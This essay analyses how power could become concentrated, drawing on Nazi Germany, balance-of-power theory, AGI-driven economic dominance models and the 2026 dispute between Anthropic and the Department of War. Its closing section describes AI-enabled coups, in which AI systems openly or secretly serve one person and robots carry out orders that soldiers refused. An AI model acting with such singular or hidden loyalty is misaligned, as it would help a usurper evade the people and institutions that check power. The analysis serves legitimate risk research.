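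The army and the president could still have removed Hitler. In the summer of 1934, army leaders were worried about the SA, the Nazi party's militia, which was far larger than the army and wanted to absorb it. On 30 June Hitler had the SA's leaders murdered, along with several conservative opponents. The army supplied weapons and transport and did not protest, even though two of its generals were among the dead. President Hindenburg died on 2 August, and Hitler took over the presidency. Soldiers swore an oath of personal obedience to him the same day. A plebiscite approved the change on 19 August, less than nineteen months after he became chancellor.

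In the German case, the number of steps to total control did not depend on the number of institutions. The seventeen state governments were separate institutions, but the chancellor could get a decree that replaced all of them, so he did not have to take over each one separately. Some institutions could have refused, but they weren't willing to do so together. The Social Democrats and the Communists had spent years treating each other as enemies, the Centre Party negotiated for itself, and the army was glad to see the SA destroyed. Each could expect to stand alone if it resisted, and this expectation helped keep them from resisting together.

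South Korea had far fewer institutions between Yoon and control of the state. It has one legislative chamber, and its provinces don't have armies or write their own criminal law. But its assembly had a clear legal right to overrule the president, and enough members from both main parties were willing to climb fences at night to use it. The Soviet plotters failed because they neglected to arrest one elected leader, Yeltsin. Extra institutions still help because a usurper is more likely to overlook someone like him, but they help much less if the captured office can lawfully replace their leaders.

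When someone seizes an office, asking whose jobs, money and police depend on it is more useful than counting the institutions outside it. American states, for example, look much more independent than the German states were. Voters elect their governors, whom no president can dismiss, and the states have their own police and tax revenue. But a president can call a state's National Guard troops into federal service, in some circumstances without the governor's consent, and a governor who wanted to resist would have to judge quickly whether other governors would do the same.

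## Why would control of one state not yet be control of the world?

Hitler gained control of Germany in nineteen months, then spent almost eleven years trying and failing to extend that control to the rest of Europe. By late 1942 he dominated most of the continent, but Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States, which agreed about little else, kept fighting him together until Germany surrendered. The courts, police forces and regional governments a usurper faces at home usually depend on the national capital for money or legal authority, whereas foreign governments have their own taxes and armies, and a usurper can't appoint a commissioner to replace them.

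### Rivals who don't unite

Balance-of-power theory predicts that when one state threatens to dominate the rest, they will ally against it, much as states did against Hitler. Threatened states can balance externally, by forming alliances, or internally, by building up their own strength and copying the leading state's weapons and methods. Modern European history fits the theory quite well, since coalitions also stopped Louis XIV and Napoleon. Kenneth Waltz, the theory's most influential proponent, wrote that domination had led to balance "through all of the centuries we can contemplate".

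Most of the evidence that states balance against a rising power came from Europe. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) looked at eight other cases, including Assyria, Rome, ancient India, China before its unification and East Asia before 1900, and found that balancing often failed. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007), a book from the same project, reports that one state came to dominate "over and over again".

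States often have good reasons not to join forces against a would-be conqueror. Stopping a conqueror benefits even states that contributed nothing, so each would rather leave the fighting to others. A weak neighbour may prefer submitting on decent terms to being destroyed, and a distant state may join the conqueror for a share of the spoils. States may also be unsure which state is the real danger, and an alliance against one may clear the way for another. Copying the leader's methods is also hard, because reforms that strengthen a state usually hurt powerful people inside it.

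Ancient China, where Qin conquered all the other states, is probably the clearest example. Between 656 and 221 BC, these states had fought, made alliances and defended their sovereignty much as European states did between 1495 and 1815. Hui argues in *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* that theorists had studied the obstacles to conquest and neglected what a determined conqueror can do about them. Conquerors can bribe or deceive members of an opposing alliance to avoid fighting them all at once. They can also reform their own state to raise more soldiers and taxes and to hold captured land. Qin conquered its last six rivals one after another between 230 and 221 BC.

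Domination in these studies means much less than total concentration of power. Kaufman and colleagues count a system as dominated if one state has political and military control over most of it. Rome qualifies, even though the Parthian Empire to its east stayed independent. Each system also covered only part of the world, and domination could be brief. The Qin dynasty collapsed within about fifteen years of unifying China.

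Wohlforth and colleagues think the leading state is likely to dominate when it can govern what it conquers, so that each conquest adds to its strength, and when no new powers can enter the system from outside. Newcomers, most notably Russia and the United States, repeatedly helped preserve the balance of power in Europe. Today's system of states already covers the whole planet, so no new power can enter. But conquest probably strengthens a state less than it did in ancient China, because nationalism makes people harder to govern against their will.

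The United States after the Cold War is evidence against both the idea that states unite against the strongest power and the idea that the strongest power can dominate the rest. The political scientist Stephen Walt estimated that in 2008 it spent more on its armed forces than all other countries combined, yet no alliance formed against it. Many states still did not obey it. It could not stop North Korea from testing a nuclear weapon in 2006, and it struggled for years to build stable governments in Iraq and Afghanistan.

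The political scientist Daniel Nexon reviewed four books on balance-of-power theory and concludes in a Duck of Minerva blog post, *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, that the evidence contradicts strong versions of the theory. The evidence might be consistent with a weak version, in which states feel pressure to balance but that pressure doesn't reliably produce a balance. If so, a usurper who threatened other countries could expect some resistance, but nobody should count on it being organised in time.

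### Nuclear deterrence

An attacker facing even a small nuclear arsenal has to destroy or intercept almost all of it, because a single warhead could kill hundreds of thousands of people. If the attacker could stop each warhead with 99% reliability, independently of the others, it would have an 82% chance of stopping all the warheads in an arsenal of twenty (0.99²⁰). Against 620, roughly China's total, the chance would be about 0.2%.

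Those odds would no longer hold if the failures were not independent. A technology that located every missile submarine, or disabled the system for sending launch orders, might stop hundreds of warheads at once. A big enough technological lead could therefore remove the threat of nuclear retaliation, which a bigger army could not do.

Deterrence also works against only some threats. The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads in 1991, and they did not prevent it from breaking up. Someone who controlled one nuclear-armed state might be able to bribe, subvert or bankrupt the leaders of the other eight without giving them a good reason to fire.

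### Singletons and decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "singleton" for a world without these obstacles. *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and effectively controls the major features of its domain. According to the EA Forum's entry on the term, a singleton could be a global democracy, a global tyranny, or not a government at all, as long as humanity behaves roughly like one coherent agent.

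A singleton differs from total concentration of power. A democratic world government could be a singleton in which billions of people had a say. A world dictator who fell after ten years would meet Hadshar's definition of total concentration, but could not have been running a singleton, because a singleton can defeat every threat to its existence.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve "complete world domination". Someone with this advantage might not use it. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, among others, suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control of them. The American government never did this. The United States had fewer than 200 bombs even in 1949 and the Soviet army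 was enormous, so we don't know if the threat would have worked, or if the American lead was a decisive advantage.

### Outgrowing everyone else

Military superiority is the obvious route to a decisive strategic advantage. Tom Davidson explores an economic route in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he calls speculative. He asks whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce more than 99% of world output without attacking anyone or breaking international norms.

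One country can't outgrow the others if every economy grows at the same steady rate. American output is about eight times British output, and if both countries grow by 3% a year, it will still be about eight times as large in a century. Davidson thinks growth may speed up once the world has artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the cognitive work people do, along with robots that can do the physical work. A country could then spend its output on more AI systems and robots, which would produce more output to spend on still more of them. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth very much.

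He represents this accelerating growth with a simple equation:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is a country's initial output, t is time, and k determines how strongly the size of a country's economy affects its growth. The equation implies that an economy's growth rate is k times its current output, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate. It also implies that output becomes infinite (a singularity) when t reaches 1/(kY₀). No real economy could reach that point, so the equation is only useful for describing growth before it.

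Suppose one country starts with 70 units of output and the rest of the world starts with 30, and the two sides neither trade nor copy each other's technology. The leader would reach its singularity at time 1/(70k), and the rest of the world would take more than twice as long.

| Fraction of the time to the leader's singularity | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
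| 0% | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| 50% | 140 | 38 | 79% |
| 90% | 700 | 49 | 93% |
| 99% | 7,000 | 52 | 99.3% |

If the leader starts by growing at 3% a year, its singularity is about 33 years away. It has 93% of world output after 30 years and more than 99% three years later, when its output is doubling roughly every twelve weeks. Davidson thinks it is plausible that economies could eventually double in weeks, but the argument depends on growth becoming extraordinarily fast. Everyone else is 74% richer than at the start but makes up only a tiny part of the world economy.

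### Trade and self-sufficiency

Countries that trade extensively grow more like a single economy, so the size of a trading bloc matters more than that of any one country in it. The United States produces about a quarter of world output at market exchange rates. If the countries producing the other 75% formed a bloc, it would outgrow the United States. By the time the bloc was 99% of the way to its singularity, the US share of world output would have fallen to about 0.5%.

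The bloc would have to hold together, though, as Napoleon's rivals did and Qin's failed to do. If the other 75% were split among five countries with 15% each that refused to trade with one another, the equation implies that the United States would have 93% of world output when it was 99% of the way to its singularity.

A country that starts with more than half of world output can outgrow everyone else even if they cooperate. Davidson thinks the United States might get there by leading in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he suggests that a similar increase would put the United States at about 70%. The figure makes sense if the eightfold increase is in output relative to everyone else's, which would take the United States from a 25% share, or a third as much as the rest of the world produces, to almost three times as much. Starting from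 the IMF's price-adjusted share of 14.6%, the same calculation gives about 58%, still a majority. China could also pass 50% if it led in AI, especially if developing more advanced systems took a huge industrial build-up. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

A country that produces most of the world's output may still not control the world if it can't make everything it needs. Advanced computer chips, for example, require machines from the Dutch company ASML, and many other steps in making them take place in different countries. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. The leading country would still have more than half of what remained, and its economy might recover quickly if growth were very fast. It could also reduce its dependence gradually, or threaten to stop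 trading in order to negotiate deals that kept it ahead.

His example assumes that the break hurts everyone equally. A country with 60% of world output would lose its majority if the break cut its output by two-thirds and everyone else's by less than half. That could easily happen, because the other countries might have most of the chip factories.

### Technological diffusion

Davidson takes the spread of technology more seriously than any other objection. Copying a technology is often much easier than inventing it, which is partly why Japan and later China grew so much faster than the United States while they were catching up. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. Even OpenAI's announcement of o1, which included a graph of how its performance improved with more computing time, helped others reproduce that kind of system.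 Competitors now trail the leading AI models by only months. They can also learn from a model's answers, hack the company that made it, or buy a robot and take it apart.

AGI could even help technology spread to other countries. The leading country would have abundant cognitive labour, but most of the world's factories, raw materials and human workers would be elsewhere. Davidson describes American AI systems teaching German workers to make better robots in German factories. Both countries would benefit, but the robots would be in Germany and could build more robots there. If several American companies competed to sell this help, German firms might keep most of the profit.

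A government could forbid these sales, but it would have to stop many companies from making a lot of money. It would also make its own country poorer in the short run to make others poorer still. Many Americans would object to treating friendly democracies this way. Davidson therefore expects a lot of diffusion by default, and thinks the United States could outgrow the rest of the world only with a large, well-coordinated effort to prevent that diffusion.

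A small group that had seized the American government might want to dominate the world for its own sake. If obedient AI systems then ran the government and much of the economy, the group could also block sales that companies or officials would otherwise have allowed. In Forethought's account, the power grab would therefore give the group a large economy to start from and remove some of the domestic disagreements that normally help other countries catch up.

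A coup might also lengthen the path to world control. The United States currently needs its democratic allies to make up a majority of world output, and they might be much less willing to share chips and technology with a dictatorship in Washington. Some scientists and engineers might leave, and the coup's leaders would still need to consolidate control at home. A coup would help them most if the country already had a majority of world output by itself, or was certain to get one without its allies.

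Davidson thinks existing allies are more likely than usurpers to try to outgrow their rivals. Democracies could extend their controls on chip exports until they had outgrown the world's authoritarian countries. China could try something similar with its partners. Power would then be very unequal between blocs, but each bloc would still contain many governments.

### Would the winners split?

A bloc that outgrew everyone else might set a dangerous example for its own members. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. Any 51 of them could trade among themselves and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on until two people were in charge of almost everything. Anyone who saw this coming might refuse to join the original 51.

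Potential members might join a bloc anyway, just as people join coups despite the risk that somebody will later overthrow them. AI might also let members make promises they couldn't break. Davidson finds two other replies more persuasive. A shared ideology, such as support for democracy, could hold a bloc together, and a single country's government could stop half of its economy from breaking away. The second reply is strong if the government is united but weaker after a coup, because dictators often lose power to their own allies, and the members of a successful conspiracy have already learned how to organise another.

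### A company instead of a country

In an appendix, Davidson asks whether a single company could outgrow the world. It would first need a monopoly on the most capable AI, perhaps by automating its own research and then buying most of the world's AI chips. The hard part would then be acquiring factories and robots. The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. If a company somehow acquired $1 trillion of its own and had nine months before rivals caught up, that capital would have to double every month to overtake the rest (nine doublings would give $512 trillion).

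In Forethought's essay, Davidson originally thought such fast growth was unlikely, because he expected physical capital to take about a year to double soon after AGI. At that rate, $1 trillion would become only $1.7 trillion in nine months. He later added that the company might have AI well beyond AGI by then, which makes faster doubling more plausible, but he still considers the scenario unlikely. A company would be better coordinated than a country and so better at keeping its technology secret, but it would also have a government above it with strong reasons to intervene.

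### RAND's model

Davidson's equation omits diffusion, so he has to consider it separately. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, includes diffusion in a model of two blocs, a leader and a follower. The leader starts between three months and two years ahead. The model tracks the gaps between the blocs in AI quality, how widely they use AI, and how much computing hardware they have. Better AI is easier to use widely, wide use generates experience that improves the AI, and the extra income pays for hardware.

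The simplest version applies when hardware is plentiful and investment responds quickly. Call the quality gap *x* and the deployment gap *z*. After the head start ends, in slightly simplified notation,

yearly change in *x* = *ax* + *βz*

yearly change in *z* = *ρx* + *cz*

The numbers *a* and *c* describe how each gap changes by itself, and each is negative if its gap tends to close as the follower copies or catches up. *β* measures how much wider use improves AI, and *ρ* how much better AI encourages wider use. Both gaps eventually close if *a* + *c* is negative and *ac* is greater than *βρ*. Otherwise even a small lead normally grows.

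Suppose *a* and *c* are both −0.2, so that a fifth of each gap would close in a year if nothing else happened. The lead disappears if *β* and *ρ* are both 0.1, because *ac* (0.04) is greater than *βρ* (0.01), but it grows if they are both 0.3, because *βρ* is then 0.09. So a lead can become self-reinforcing even though technology is constantly spreading to the follower. Scarce hardware slows the leader down, but it can also protect the lead if the richer bloc can afford to build much more of it.

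*a* could also be positive, meaning that better AI speeds up the development of still better AI. Researchers call a strong version of this an intelligence explosion. Since *c* is always negative in the model, *ac* would then be negative, and the lead would grow whatever the values of *β* and *ρ*.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with widely varying assumptions. Depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment, the gap between the blocs tended to close in 20–24% of runs. In 39–62%, the leading bloc's income per person was at least 100 times the follower's by year 20. In the rest, the lead grew too slowly to reach that threshold, and the leader was on average only about 30% richer. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the blocs converged.

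These percentages depend on the simulations' assumptions, so they should not be read as probabilities. Sytsma chose *a* at random from −0.30 to 0.50, with every value equally likely, so five runs in eight had a positive value and diverged automatically. Of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 96% included an intelligence explosion. If such explosions are unlikely, extreme outcomes should be far less common than they were in the simulations.

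Sytsma also tested what happens if the follower fights back once the leader is five times richer. The most effective policy was to restrict the leader's access to advanced chips and make it harder for it to expand its hardware. A strong version of this policy prevented the 100-fold gap in 93% of cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only about 12% of cases with one. Acting earlier helped. In the slower cases the follower might have years to act, but it would have to recognise the danger while the leader's advantage still looked fairly ordinary.

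The model assumes that AI can perfectly replace human workers and reliably does what its operators want. It doesn't explicitly include trade, or third countries that could form an alliance. It also assumes that the follower's tendency to catch up stays proportional to the gap. If catching up became easier as the gap grew, a runaway lead could level off at a large but finite size.

Sytsma and Davidson disagree most about how deliberately a leading country must act to become dominant. Davidson thinks it would need to work hard to keep its technology from spreading. In Sytsma's model, it can pull away without trying to, as long as its advantages build up faster than the follower can copy them. If Sytsma is right, a coup matters less for creating a dominant country and more for deciding who controls it.

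### Claims in space

A leading economy would eventually run out of new technology to discover. Its growth would then slow, and other countries could catch up. But Davidson thinks space might make the lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest would have far more energy than everyone else combined.

A country with 90% of world output could keep that share just by claiming 90% of the solar system's resources while it was ahead. It could increase its share if the first to arrive could shut others out, but Davidson doesn't know whether that would be possible. Other countries might also try to stop it. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids states from claiming territory in space, but a state with most of the world's output might not be deterred by the treaty.

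### From wealth to control

Neither model goes as far as someone ruling the world. Forethought deliberately sets military responses aside, and Sytsma says turning economic dominance into political or military dominance would depend on institutions, deterrence and people's choices. North Korea produces well under 0.1% of world output, yet its nuclear weapons help deter far richer countries from invading.

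Rivals might also act before they became so small. In the example where the leader starts with 70% of world output, it takes about 17 years to reach 79%. During that time the others could still afford large armies, and some would probably have nuclear weapons. They could sabotage data centres or threaten war. But each might hope another country would take the risk, and a leader that grew rich peacefully might never do anything alarming enough to unite them.

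The leader might not need to conquer other countries. A country with 0.5% of world output could keep its own courts, taxes and criminal law while having almost no influence over which AI systems people built or who used the resources of space. If those were the only important decisions left, the country's independence would not prevent total concentration of power.

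## Who makes the decisions about frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time. In late 2026, three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest publicly available models, and xAI, Meta and several Chinese developers compete with them. The companies' executives decide which models to train, and no American law requires them to get permission first. But most of the companies depend on the same few chip suppliers, and governments and courts have a growing say in who may use the finished models.

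### Chips and data centres

Nvidia designs most of the chips that AI companies use. Analysts usually put its share of AI chip sales at 80% or more. Its share of the world's AI computing power is smaller because Google and Amazon design their own chips and use many of them in-house. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's share of computing power was around 60% in late 2025.

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of these chips. It produces roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips, and the market research firm TrendForce put its share of all contract chipmaking at about 70% in 2025. An AI company that switches from Nvidia's chips to Google's still depends on TSMC, which depends on ASML's machines.

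Ownership of data centres is somewhat less concentrated. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together received just over 60% of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025, according to Synergy Research Group. That figure is only a rough guide to who controls AI computing, because it covers rented computing of every kind and leaves out the chips that companies such as Meta keep for themselves. Some of these firms also invest in their customers or compete with them. Anthropic, for example, rents computing power from Amazon and Google, which both own shares in it, and Google sells a rival model.

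Nvidia's large market share lets it choose which customers get scarce chips first, but it doesn't decide what those customers train. The US government can overrule Nvidia on some sales by forbidding exports of advanced chips to China. Someone who seized TSMC's factories could stop most of the world from expanding its AI capacity, which no AI developer could do. But they would need Dutch machines, imported materials and thousands of cooperative engineers to keep making chips, and they still wouldn't have a frontier model.

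### Who may use the models

Developers of closed models either run them on computers they control or license them to chosen partners, so they can set conditions and cut customers off. Developers of open-weight models publish the models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with enough computing power can then run the model, and the developer can't take it back.

Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) reports a longer gap in cybersecurity, one of the more dangerous skills.

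A company that refuses to sell a capability can therefore expect others to give it away before long. A few months may still be a long time if someone is using the capability to attack computer systems that nobody has had time to repair. Raschka compared only publicly available models, and a developer may keep a stronger one to itself.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to its Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity work. It briefed senior American officials before letting anyone outside the company use the model. So a private company drew up the first list of who could use a tool with obvious military value. The government has also intervened in such choices. It restricted two later Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and lifted the restrictions after a dispute of several weeks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says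 Trump administration lifted restrictions*.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

A larger dispute began over how the American armed forces could use Claude, Anthropic's main family of models. The fullest public account is in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, on terms that allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year defence agreement worth up to $200 million.

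That autumn the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to fight without human control, and that AI allowed kinds of domestic surveillance that lawmakers had not anticipated. The department thought a supplier should not restrict lawful military operations. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to include an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

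Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department, and he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies. Alternatively, he might treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry for national defence, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

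Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Departments that relied on Claude had six months to replace it, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic didn't help in the meantime. Several agencies cut off access the same day.

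The government then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws. The US District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) noted in a March opinion that no domestic company had ever received this label, which the government normally reserves for adversaries who might sabotage its systems. Negotiations continued, and on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the first designation, the department's chief negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close".

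### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in San Francisco and Washington on 9 March, because the two laws send challenges to different courts. The courts reached opposite conclusions.

| Government action | What it did | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order to federal agencies | Ended all federal use of Anthropic's products | Blocked by the San Francisco court |
| Hegseth's order to contractors | Barred military contractors from any business with Anthropic | Struck down by the San Francisco court |
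| First designation, under a defence procurement law | Excluded Anthropic from the department's national security systems | Struck down by the San Francisco court |
| Second designation, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act | Kept Anthropic's products out of defence contracts | Upheld by the Washington court, with a request for a rehearing |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the first three measures on 26 March and ruled against them on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which violated the First Amendment, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic didn't meet the law's definition of a supply chain risk. But she did not accept the company's argument that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she said the department was free to buy AI from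 other suppliers.

The appeals court in Washington had been more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement during a war, MeriTalk reported. The law firm A&O Shearman warned that contractors therefore still had to follow rules under the second law, even though Lin had suspended the first designation.

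On 25 September the Washington court upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought Hegseth had acted reasonably, because an AI model with too many constraints might shut down unexpectedly and make an operation fail. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim that Lin had accepted a month earlier.

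On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company argues the decision exposes American firms to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

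For now, Anthropic can sell to civilian agencies, and defence contractors can use Claude for their other work. It can't supply the department.

### What each side could do to the other

Michael had justified the first designation partly by warning that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic produced evidence, which the government did not rebut, that once the department had a model, Anthropic couldn't alter it, shut it down or see what anyone typed into it. The two restrictions were promises in a contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

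The government's lawyers then emphasised a different risk, that Anthropic might secretly build its own moral and political judgements into the next version of Claude. The department tests each new model before using it, but the tests might miss subtle changes. The lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other model whose workings nobody fully understands. A developer under a usurper's control could make much more harmful changes, and its customers would have the same difficulty detecting them.

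Thayer (2026) makes a better case for the department in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's policies. He accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses. Many people who dislike Hegseth's methods would agree that elected governments should decide how their armies fight. Anthropic could reply that it had offered to help the department move to another supplier. A company that tells the department to use another supplier isn't controlling how the army fights, though its refusal may be more of a constraint if nobody else has an equally good product.

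OpenAI announced a deal with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. By June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 11 September, Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reported that the department had almost finished moving its classified work. Anthropic's refusal therefore caused the department some months of disruption and may have left it with a worse model, but did not stop it from getting AI on its own terms.

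Several developers are therefore a weaker check on a government than several veto players. One refusal is enough to block a law that needs four parties' consent, but all four AI developers would have to refuse to stop a government that needs only one of them as a supplier. If each developer independently had a 50% chance of refusing, the government would find a willing supplier 94% of the time (1 − 0.5⁴). The developers could lower that figure by agreeing on common limits, and some of their staff might support such an agreement. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic while their employers competed with it for business.

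The government could do more to Anthropic than Anthropic could do to it. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company because they were worried about doing business with it. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it at least half of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

Most of that harm depended on measures that Lin suspended within a month. Anthropic then recovered well enough to go public in November, in what the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering ever. Investors valued it at about $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day of trading. It's hard to know how a smaller company would have coped, or how Anthropic would have without the injunction.

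The government also had reasons not to ruin Anthropic. While government lawyers were defending the designations, other officials were discussing how to work with the company on Mythos, which the National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun using. Anthropic's lead gave it some protection, but perhaps only until a rival or an open-weight developer caught up.

### Regulators, states and private plaintiffs

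The Department of War is only one of the bodies pressuring AI companies. The Federal Trade Commission confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* reports that the company expected possible changes to how it designs its models. But the commission is a less independent check than it would have been a year earlier, because the president can now dismiss its members at will. The president could use both the commission and the Department of War against an uncooperative developer, or tell both to leave a friendly one alone.

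State governments are harder for a president to control. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the deadline to 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a first violation can cost them up to $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of that revenue. Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

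None of the three states requires companies to get approval before training a model. The laws mainly give outsiders information, which would help them notice a developer planning something alarming but might not help them stop it. Rules abroad are stricter in some ways. The European Union can fine developers who don't assess and reduce the most serious risks from their models, and China requires companies to register chatbots with the authorities before offering them to the public.

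Private plaintiffs have asked for more than any regulator has. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models, as Claims Journal reports in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026). They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices, and a court may well be reluctant to apply those laws so broadly. Lawsuits over money have had more success. Anthropic kept its models but agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had used pirated books, and a judge gave the settlement final approval in July.

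These bodies can obstruct a company that wants more power, and because they are independent of one another, it is difficult for the company to win them all over. They are less useful against a president who wants a company's help. A state can fine a developer for failing to report an incident, but it has no authority over what the developer agrees to do for the armed forces.

### Will there be more developers or fewer?

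Experts disagree about whether frontier AI will stay so concentrated. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, received 362 responses to a survey it ran from 30 April to 16 June 2026. Brandt and Segal report in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* that 46% of respondents expected only two or three actors to be able to develop frontier models in 2035, while 54% expected the ability to spread to dozens of states and other actors.

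Respondents moved a slider from 0 (two or three developers) to 100 (dozens), so someone who chose 45 counted as expecting concentration without necessarily expecting just three developers. Only 10% chose a number between 40 and 60, which limits this problem. Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, suggest that respondents who expect concentration think better models will keep requiring more data and computing power, which few organisations can afford. The others, in their view, expect breakthroughs that make frontier models smaller and cheaper.

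CFR recruited the respondents by emailing its own members and a network of foreign policy institutes, and it doesn't present them as a representative sample. Of those who described themselves, 84% lived in North America, 28% worked mainly on international relations or security, and only 17% mainly on AI or computer science. The respondents knew a lot about how states behave, but the answer may depend more on the cost of training models.

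Age made a big difference:

| Age | Respondents | Expected concentration |
|---|---|---|
| 35–49 | 65 | 61% |
| 50–64 | 64 | 53% |
| 65 and over | 95 | 32% |

The oldest group was also the largest, and excluding it would have reversed the majority: about 57% of the other respondents in the table expected concentration. Brandt and Segal don't establish why older respondents were more likely to expect diffusion. These respondents might remember computers and the internet spreading from a few institutions to the general public, or they might follow AI less closely.

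Three-quarters of CFR's respondents expected companies and other non-state actors to gain leverage over states by 2035. But more than 60% said that a government takeover of a leading laboratory would further concentrate the ability to build frontier AI. A slightly larger share said that the release of a major open-source frontier model would spread that ability.

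## Could AI turn many steps into one or two?

Someone who seized a leading AI developer today would still have to overcome the army, the courts, the civil service and the company's rivals. These are separate steps because different people run each institution, and a usurper has to persuade, frighten or replace them. If AI systems did most of the work in all these institutions, a usurper who controlled those systems might have very few people to win over or remove.

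Davidson, Hadshar and Lukas Finnveden explore this possibility in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They consider AI that outperforms the best human experts in areas such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots capable of replacing soldiers. They describe three ways it could help someone seize power: AI systems could openly obey one person, AI systems could secretly serve one person, or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves.

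### Soldiers and officials who don't refuse

An AI system has singular loyalty if it openly obeys one person or small group above the law or the institution it serves. In 1991 the Soviet coup plotters doubted that their troops would attack the Russian parliament, and in 2024 President Yoon's soldiers held back at South Korea's National Assembly. Robots with singular loyalty would have carried out the orders in both cases.

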